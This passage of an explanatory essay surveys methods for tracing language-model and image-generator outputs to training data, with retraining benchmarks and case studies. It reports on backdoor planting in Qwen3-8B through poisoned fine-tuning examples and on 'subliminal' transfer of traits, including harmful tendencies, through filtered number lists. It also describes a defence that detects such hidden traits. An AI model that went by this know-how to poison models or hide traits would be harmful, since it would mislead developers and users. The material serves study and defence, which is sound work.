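For the model that learns an average, the loss on the 9 is (prediction − 9)². At a prediction of 5, its gradient is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. This gradient rises by 2 for every unit the prediction rises, so the Hessian is 2. The behaviour is the prediction itself, so its gradient is 1. The estimate for removing the 9 is therefore

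(1/3) × 1 × (1/2) × (−8) ≈ −1.33

The true change is −2. The estimate is too small because the influence function uses only the rate of change at the example's normal weight of 1. If the 9 has weight *w*, the prediction is (6 + 9*w*) / (2 + *w*). Near *w* = 1, the prediction falls at a rate of 1.33 per unit of weight removed, but the rate grows to 3 as *w* approaches zero.

In this model, the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, which is two-thirds with three examples and 99.9% with a thousand. If language models behaved like averages, the formula would be extremely accurate for them because their datasets are huge.

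The influence function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a neural network that far, as *Under the Influence* points out. The Hessian may also have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so a small change to the training data may not lead to a single new set of weights. Even where the formula applies, the Hessian is too large to use directly. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion rows and columns.

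Researchers therefore approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which later studies still use as a baseline. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such approximations can go badly wrong. If the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, a small error in the Hessian can become a large error in its inverse.

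### Ways to estimate influence, and what they cost

Methods for estimating influence fall into four main families.

| Family | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train again without the example and compare the two models | At least one training run per example |
| Influence functions | Apply the formula above with an approximate Hessian | A gradient for every training example |
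| Following the training path | Trace the example's effect through the updates made during training | Saved checkpoints, or a replay of training |
| Models fitted to many retrainings | Train on many random subsets, then learn to predict the output from which examples each subset included | Many training runs in advance |

The last family includes a version of Shapley values that divides the credit for an output among training examples instead of words. Once researchers have done the training runs, predicting the effect of other changes to the data takes little compute. But these methods need so many runs that researchers have mostly used them on small models.

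Influence functions avoid retraining, but their gradients take up a lot of space. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its gradients for 232,585 training passages would contain about 29 trillion numbers. Researchers can compute them again for each set of queries, which is slow, or store compressed versions, which loses information. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by storing each gradient as the product of two much smaller tables. Its most accurate version scored all 232,585 passages for 487 queries in under five minutes, while EK-FAC took 20 hours. Both methods also needed six or seven hours of preparation.

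Methods that follow the training path use more information than the finished model contains. One of the simplest, TracIn, compares the gradients of the example and the query at several checkpoints and adds up the results. More elaborate methods estimate how a change at one update would have affected all the later ones. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a large error in some of these. The methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over part of earlier updates. The paper derives a version that accounts for these differences.

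Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the influence function exactly. Their method works backwards through every update in a training run to calculate how the final output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Explaining one prediction takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the method suits a few important outputs. EK-FAC takes more compute for a single prediction but hardly any more for each additional one.

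In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for large sets of predictions. One backward run can measure any weighted combination of predictions, so they choose a few combinations and estimate the individual influences from the results.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that an exact score adds up effects over every update in a chosen stretch of training, so it is defined only for that stretch. A score for fine-tuning therefore does not measure the influence of pretraining text. Ilyas and Engstrom's method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Developers may need to modify their training procedure to achieve this, or leave the first few hundred updates out of the calculation.

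In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the question and ask how training the model on its output would affect its loss on each training passage. Starting from the finished model, they make ten updates that raise the probability of the output and, separately, ten that lower it. They rank the training passages by how much the loss on each differs between the two resulting models. The influence function gives some support for this reversal, because if the behaviour is the loss on the query, swapping the query and the training example doesn't change the result.

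The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each training passage, but it needs two full passes over the training data. Because it discards the direction of the difference, it doesn't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely. It also scores each passage separately, so it would miss passages that matter only in combination.

### This model, or models like it

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Most attribution methods therefore predict what newly trained models would do on average if an example were removed from the training data. But someone who asks why a particular model gave an answer wants to know what that model would have done without the example.

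Ilyas and Engstrom make this second question precise by fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so that any difference between the two runs comes from the data. This gives a definite answer for one model, but the answer may depend on which random choices were fixed. An example might matter only because it came late in training, and a run with a different order might not depend on it. A developer deciding whether to remove a source from future training data would care more about the average effect across runs.

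### How well the estimates match retraining

Testing an estimate still requires some retraining. In the most common test, researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, use the influence scores to predict the output without each subset, and retrain without that subset to get the actual output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means they are ranked in the same order. Other tests remove a single example. The table shows results for language models.

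| Source | Method | Model | Left out in retraining | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Exact influence | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact influence | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 backward runs for 500 predictions | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.55 |
| Deng and colleagues | Training path, corrected for AdamW | GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example from one update | 0.73–0.84 |
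| Deng and colleagues | Training path, corrected for AdamW | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | 0.28–0.67 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | EK-FAC | GPT-2 small | Random half | 0.39 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | LoRIF | GPT-2 small | Random half | 0.34 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | LoRIF | GPT-2 small, 1,024 passages | One example | 0.40 |

These figures can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in the data removed and in whether they fix or average over randomness. But they show that near-perfect prediction is possible under favourable conditions. On Gemma-2B, exact influence scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may come from the test, which used one specific model, while those methods were designed to predict averages. The same caution applies to the results for an image classifier, where exact influence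 scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25.

Exact influence is still a straight-line estimate, as in the averaging example, so it becomes less accurate as researchers remove more data. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an image classifier, exact influence scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the examples and 0.78 when they removed 5%. On the fine-tuned language model, it scored above 0.99 in both cases, but those results covered only 2,048 fine-tuning examples.

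If a method's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects, and both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the method would put two examples in the right order about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but a user couldn't rely on it to decide which of two pages mattered more.

The results of Deng and colleagues depend heavily on how the developers trained the model. Correcting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, and for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The estimates were best when the learning rate was small, because a straight line then approximates each update better. Errors build up over later updates, which makes the influence of early training examples harder to estimate. The test was fairly narrow, since it removed an example from a single update and left it in place if it appeared again.

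Li, Le and colleagues' test of single examples is closer to the usual meaning of influence. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages and randomly chose 50 to test. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and order of examples. The researchers averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds and compared the averages with each method's attribution scores for 487 queries. The correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type.

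They chose the 50 passages at random, so this result doesn't show how reliable the top of the ranking is, which is the part most users will look at. Another experiment gives some evidence about that. For each of ten queries, Li, Le and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 1% of the 232,585 passages and retrained the model three times. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 2.87 on average. When they removed the lowest-ranked 1% instead, perplexity fell by 0.68. So the scores could separate large groups of helpful passages from large groups of harmful ones, even though they were unreliable for individual passages.

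Berdoz and colleagues also tested their rankings by retraining. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg and had it write four passages. For each passage, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training excerpts that a method ranked highest (0.1% to 0.6% of the data) and trained a new model from scratch. The loss on the four passages rose more when they removed the excerpts chosen by their own method than when they removed those chosen by three other methods, two of which looked only for similar text. This is direct evidence about complete generated passages, which most studies don't test, but four passages from one very small model are too few to show how often the method works.

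An attribution method that agrees more closely with retraining may not be better at every task. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that chance affects the retrained models too, so a method that matches them more closely won't necessarily find more of the relevant examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered the data.

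Ley and colleagues try to build models whose outputs are easier to trace to training data. Their model, PRISM, makes each prediction mainly from a small set of learned patterns, called prototypes, which training keeps close to groups of real examples. Researchers can store which prototypes each training example used and look them up later. On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. But Ley and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing PRISM's rankings with EK-FAC's, which they consider a strong reference but not the truth. Without retraining tests, these results don't show whether PRISM's scores predict the effect of removing training data.

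### Tests on larger models

Li, Le and colleagues scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus 70B, the largest model in these studies, and 2.2 million for the much smaller Olmo 3 7B. Preparing the scores for Apertus took up to 200 hours on two high-end processors. Retraining such models repeatedly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers gave each model one more update on the examples ranked highest for a response and measured how much more probable the response became. The increase was about twice as large when LoRIF ranked the examples as when LoGRA did.

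This test shows that the chosen examples can push the finished model towards the response, but not that the model would have responded differently without them. In GPT-2 small, methods that did well on this test also tended to do well when the researchers retrained the model, which is a reason to take the test seriously. It still calls for caution, because in Li, Zhao and colleagues' classifier, the rankings for one extra update and for training to a new optimum were almost unrelated.

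Li, Zhao and colleagues did retrain a model of a size that people use. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions and used 500 of them to plant a backdoor. These 500 contained a certain phrase in a certain context, paired with a wrong answer. Another 500 examples contained the phrase in a harmless context, paired with the right answer. After training, the backdoor worked on 80.9% of test questions.

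The researchers then used TracIn to rank the examples by their influence on the score of the wrong answer. When they removed the top 10% and fine-tuned the model again, the backdoor worked only 5.3% of the time, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. Removing exactly the 500 planted examples reduced the rate to 5.0%. TracIn's success depended on which behaviour they measured. When they used the loss on the explanation that came with the answer, TracIn was no better than chance at finding the planted examples. Three other methods found few of them even with the score of the answer, and removing the examples they selected left the backdoor almost intact.

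This is a convincing case of tracing a behaviour to its training examples, but it was easier than most real cases. The researchers knew that a small group of examples had caused the behaviour, and they searched only a few thousand. Ordinary behaviour often depends on data spread throughout pretraining.

Matlin and colleagues describe how researchers used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a 160-million-parameter model, pretrained on a billion tokens, produce toxic text. Removing the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning the worst ones, toxicity fell to between a quarter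 and a tenth of its earlier level in models of up to a billion parameters.

The successful method didn't remove documents, so it doesn't show what removing them would have done. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of data are different interventions, and that evidence about one doesn't establish the effect of another. They add that data which helped a model earlier may help little in later training, because the model has already learned from it.

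None of these studies removed data from the full pretraining corpus of a deployed model and retrained the model. Li, Le and colleagues leave tests at that scale to future work. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has 5.9 trillion tokens, 5,900 times as many as the one in the toxicity experiment, and a single page is a tiny part of it. A developer can calculate an influence score for that page, but these experiments don't show how closely the score would match the effect of leaving the page out.

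## When no single training example is responsible

Influence scores can be accurate and still be close to zero for every training example. This happens when the model can learn the same thing from many examples, which researchers call redundancy. Suppose the model that learns an average is trained on 2, 4, 9 and 9, so it predicts 6. Removing either 9 lowers the prediction by 1, but removing both lowers it by 3, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects. This difference grows with the number of 9s.

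| Training examples | Prediction | Effect of removing one 9 | Effect of removing every 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and one 9 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2, 4 and two 9s | 6 | −1 | −3 |
| 2, 4 and ten 9s | 8 | −0.09 | −5 |

Now suppose the model only outputs whether the average is "high" (above 4.5) or "low". With 2, 4, 9 and 9, it outputs "high". Removing any one example doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one example at a time would find no example responsible. Removing both 9s changes the output to "low". Either 9 is sufficient for "high", just as either of two words in a prompt can be sufficient for an output. Shapley values would give each 9 half the credit.

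### Image generators with one artist missing

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether this happens in diffusion models, image generators that, like FLUX.1, start from random noise. For each generated image, they asked what the model would have generated from the same noise if its training data had lacked one unit, which could be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They repeated this for every unit and called the largest resulting change the image's counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

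To avoid retraining for every unit, Dai and Gifford built each generator as an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained components. Suppose an ensemble has four components and each unit is used to train two of them. Unit A is used for components 1 and 2, and unit B for components 1 and 3. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes all of A's influence, but some of B's remains in component 3. Four components can separate six units in this way, and that number grows very quickly as components are added. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, had 22 components, enough for about 705,000 units.

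They trained 24 ensembles on training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, including handwritten digits, clothes, faces and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training sets grew, whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by content. Training-set size predicted the pixel-based radius better (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the content-based one (R² of 0.59). The radius also shrank in the six ensembles where a unit was a person and the two where it was an artist.

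Omitting a single image might matter less in a larger dataset simply because the image is a smaller share of the data. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a set of digits into 96 groups and omitted one group at a time, which removed about 1% of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the data grew from 256 to 8,192 images. To check whether the ensembles were causing the effect, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, two on full sets of 256 and 1,024 digits and 1,280 that each left out one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. These results are good evidence that the effect is real, although retraining was practical only for very small datasets.

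They then looked for images that no omission changed at all. Tiny fluctuations make an exact match almost impossible when pixels can take any shade, so they trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. According to the 2024 version, each omission removed one of 190 random groups, or about 316 training images. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 stayed identical after every omission, so completely unattributable images exist, but they made up only 0.4% of this sample. The word "often" in the paper's title depends mainly on radii that are small but not zero, and people can disagree about how small a change must be before it stops mattering.

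Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could use such results in a copyright dispute to argue that its model didn't need access to a particular work. But the same test might show, for each artist separately, that the model didn't need that artist's work, even though it couldn't have learned to paint with none of their work. Dai and Gifford stress that their results concern single units and don't rule out attributing an image to a larger part of the data.

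### Redundancy in text

Dai and Gifford expect the same effect in other kinds of models, because they think it comes from redundancy in the data. They didn't test language models, and the result may not carry over. In a language model, a tiny change in probability can alter one random draw and therefore all the text that follows. Researchers who compare finished texts could then conclude that omitting a training example changed the output, while those who compare probabilities could find almost no change. Models can also memorise particular training items. Dai and Gifford cite evidence that even image generators trained on about a billion images produce near copies of them, at a rate of around one in a million.

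The closest experiment on a language model is by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some answers appeared only once in the full set. Others appeared in five versions, four of which had one token replaced at random. They measured how much each record helped the model predict that record and every other one by comparing copies trained on the record with copies that weren't.

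For a unique record, the most influential training example (usually the record itself) had 9.1 times as much influence as the next. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3. The models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, scoring 0.36 on a measure of overlap with the true answer, compared with 0.07 for unique records. Repetition made the text easier to reproduce, and the models depended less on any one copy. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary answers lack a single source, because its targets were training records rather than new text that the models had composed.

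Redundancy also makes influence harder to estimate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces a benchmark, released in October 2026, that tests this by changing one property of the data at a time. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it, so a good attribution method should rank those documents first.

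When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another gradient-based method, it fell from about 90% to less than 10%. Adding distractors, which are irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, reduced TRAK's share to almost zero and also made EK-FAC worse. Increasing the number of facts had less effect.

The benchmark also helped identify a cause. Methods like these usually take the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If *p* is 0.99, this factor makes the gradient 100 times smaller. The tokens that state a well-learned fact can therefore count for very little, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Using a loss without this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens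 raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

The change of loss also helped in a retraining test on another benchmark. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. So some apparent failures to find a source come from the method, not from redundancy. But even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that any one of 50 documents was necessary, since the other 49 might have taught the model the same fact.

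### Resemblance and cause

In the benchmark of invented facts, a simple search for shared words worked well because the made-up names appeared in few other documents. Resemblance is much less reliable when many training items are similar. Dai and Gifford tested this by attributing each generated image to the training image it most resembled, then removing that image's whole unit from the training data. If the new output still most resembled the removed image, the attribution was wrong, because the model could produce the resemblance without that image.

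Some attributions change for unrelated reasons, so they compared this result with what happened when they removed a random unit:

false attribution rate = (share unchanged after removing the attributed unit) / (share unchanged after removing a random unit)

If 60% of attributions survive the removal of the supposed source and 80% survive the removal of something else, the false attribution rate is 60/80, or 75%. The rate rose as the training sets grew.

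In one of their examples, a model trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting attributed to either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different image. In another example, a model trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, and removing everything by Jones left that image largely unchanged.

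The best-known tool for finding matches in text is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models. It searches 4.6 trillion training tokens in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Its index lists the training text from every starting position in sorted order, much as a dictionary lists words. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest stretch starting there that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain rare tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole exchange.

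OLMoTrace can show that a phrase in a model's output also appears in its training data, and where. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words on web pages that a user could open and check. In another, a model solved a competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The model may have learned the step from that example, but it might have been able to do the calculation without it. The developers say that users shouldn't interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output.

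The matches may also be in a less important part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself. A search for exact wording can miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name broke up the match.

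### Memorised passages

Resemblance is better evidence when the match is long and distinctive. A model is very unlikely to produce a particular 50-token passage from a novel unless its training data contained that passage in some form. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books. It is reasonable to name the book as the source in such a case, but it may be impossible to identify which copy of the text the model learned from, since the researchers think some models learned certain passages from quotations elsewhere without training on the whole book.

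In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete correctly from the first half. They found 151,598 such passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of the collected passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could no longer complete most of the passages, so those completions had depended on the deleted text.

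But the models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. Every passage the researchers looked up had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could complete only about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A memorised passage therefore often comes from all the versions of a text, including quotations and slightly altered copies.

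The altered copies can be hard to recognise. In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a recent text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write out the original, although no long stretch of it appeared in the fine-tuning data.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In some experiments, the data that changed a model's behaviour had no visible connection with that behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler,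 He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies this way.

Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as software, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. Someone reading those sentences to find the cause of the student's preference would probably have expected the opposite effect. The effect was weaker for most other animals and not statistically significant for owls.

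*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect with number lists and found that it varied widely. In one Qwen model, lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming Trump from 0.06% to about 78%. Lists from elephant-loving and dog-loving teachers made the same model less likely to name those animals, and a model from the French company Mistral hardly changed. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

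The most likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts which numbers the teacher picks, through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same connections, so learning to imitate the numbers also moves it towards the preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried meaningful clues about animals.

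The signal can be spread unevenly over the data. Hadley and Gultepe cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that most of it came from a small share of tokens, those where the teacher chose differently than a model without the preference would have. Finding these tokens requires access to the models, because these numbers look as random as the rest.

It is unclear how much this matters outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the experiments on open-weight models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also usually faded when the system prompt differed from the one used in fine-tuning. In one case, a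 student named wolves in 50% of answers with the original system prompt but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. But Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't say how it works.

Where the effect does occur, developers may be able to find the trait without finding the examples that carried it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares how the weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from task-specific skills should vary. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in one direction, and by 8, 1, 5 and 2 in another. The second direction has the larger average, 4 compared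 with 1. However, dividing each average by the variance of its four values gives 200 for the first direction and about 0.5 for the second, so the first is more likely to be the trait.

Egan and colleagues then exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. In their tests on animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects. The method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance, but it does require suspecting the teacher and obtaining several different datasets from it. The calculation returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a developer still has to check whether exaggerating it changes the model's preferences or only its skill at the tasks.

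## Finding the training cause of a recurring behaviour

Developers may be able to find out why a model has a certain habit even if they can't tell which page led it to name Darwin. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 1% of its replies, and the next version uses it in 3%. A single reply containing the phrase is almost no evidence of the change, because either version could have written it. But in ten thousand replies from each version, the phrase would appear in about 100 from the first and 300 from the second, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

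Developers can also compare how often the habit appears under different system prompts or for different kinds of question, and count it at successive checkpoints to see when it began. Redundancy is also less of a problem, because even if thousands of training examples taught the habit, they may share a source, such as one dataset or one reward, that a developer can examine or remove as a whole.

### The goblins

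OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began its investigation by looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across the word "goblin" a few times and asked colleagues to include it in the search. They found that since the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. This showed that the change was real, and its timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but timing alone couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a change in what people were asking about.

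Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt, and the Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

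The comparison couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from the interests of the people who chose it. But when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The same people presumably kept using ChatGPT, so the drop is good evidence that the prompt had increased mentions.

The prompt didn't explain why the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

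Even a small preference of this kind can affect training, because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts mention goblins and score 0.8 while the others score 0.6, training makes every token in those two attempts more likely, including "goblin".

OpenAI compared answers to the same task, so a difference in subject can't explain the result, but the answers may have differed in other ways. If playful answers tend to contain goblins, a reward for playfulness would score answers with "goblin" higher whether or not it responded to the word itself. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The distinction may not matter much for explaining the habit, since training would make the word more probable either way.

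A third of the mentions came from answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI therefore tracked both kinds of answer through training. Mentions rose in both at the same time and by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But it is the weakest step in the argument, since a separate cause that affected all answers could have produced the same pattern.

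OpenAI also suggests that later models could have picked up the habit from their fine-tuning data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and these could have included highly rewarded answers that mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. This data might explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't explain the increase, because GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality.

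The most direct test would be to train a model again without the reward, keep everything else the same, and count how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI doesn't describe such an experiment. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. If a later model mentions goblins less often, that will support the explanation as a whole, but it won't show how much the reward and the data each contributed, because OpenAI changed both.

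### One particular goblin

The investigation explains why goblin mentions became more frequent, but not why any particular answer contains one. If changes in training caused the whole 175% rise, there would now be 275 mentions for every 100 at the old rate, and about 64% of mentions would be due to the changes. The counts don't identify which ones. An answer about a fantasy game might mention goblins whatever the reward had been. Similarly, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in the fine-tuning data were legitimate.

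To explain a single mention of "goblin", a researcher would have to examine the conversation in which it appeared. Deleting parts of the prompt would show whether the user's words or the system prompt made the word likely. Running the same text through a model trained without the reward would show how much the reward had increased that likelihood. Both tests would measure only changes in the word's probability, because the program draws each token at random.

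### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved during training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker with a particular first language.

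In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to have been the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it and hardly referred to other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

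The prompts gave little reason to think any of this about the user, so the researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would have to pick up faint signs of the user's first language to predict the language of the response. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

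This match is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers had described the faulty data before they found it, and such data would also explain why the model paid so much attention to weak clues. Anthropic goes further and calls the data the cause, but neither the paper nor the announcement reports training a version of Opus without those examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues did run that test on a backdoor they had planted, and it almost stopped working after they removed the examples their method had identified.

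### Tracing part of a network to its training data

In the language case, researchers got from activations to training data by making a good guess. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) try to calculate this step in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They adapt the influence function to measure how a training example affects one part of the network rather than the model's answer. To do this, they replace the gradient of the answer with the gradient of a score for how well the part does its job, and include only that part's weights.

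They mainly studied induction heads. The attention in each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and an induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, the head helps predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears.

Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores for the training data of four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when these heads form. They then repeated that part of training with the same random seeds and data order. Leaving out the highest-scoring examples (at most 10% of the total) slowed the heads' development, and adding extra copies of them sped it up. Leaving out or repeating random examples made little difference. Confirming the causes in the goblin and language cases would require this kind of retraining.

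Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, database rows and one repeated meaningless string. To test whether the repetition mattered, the researchers had a language model extract patterns from 2,000 top examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text to the training data raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in the four models.

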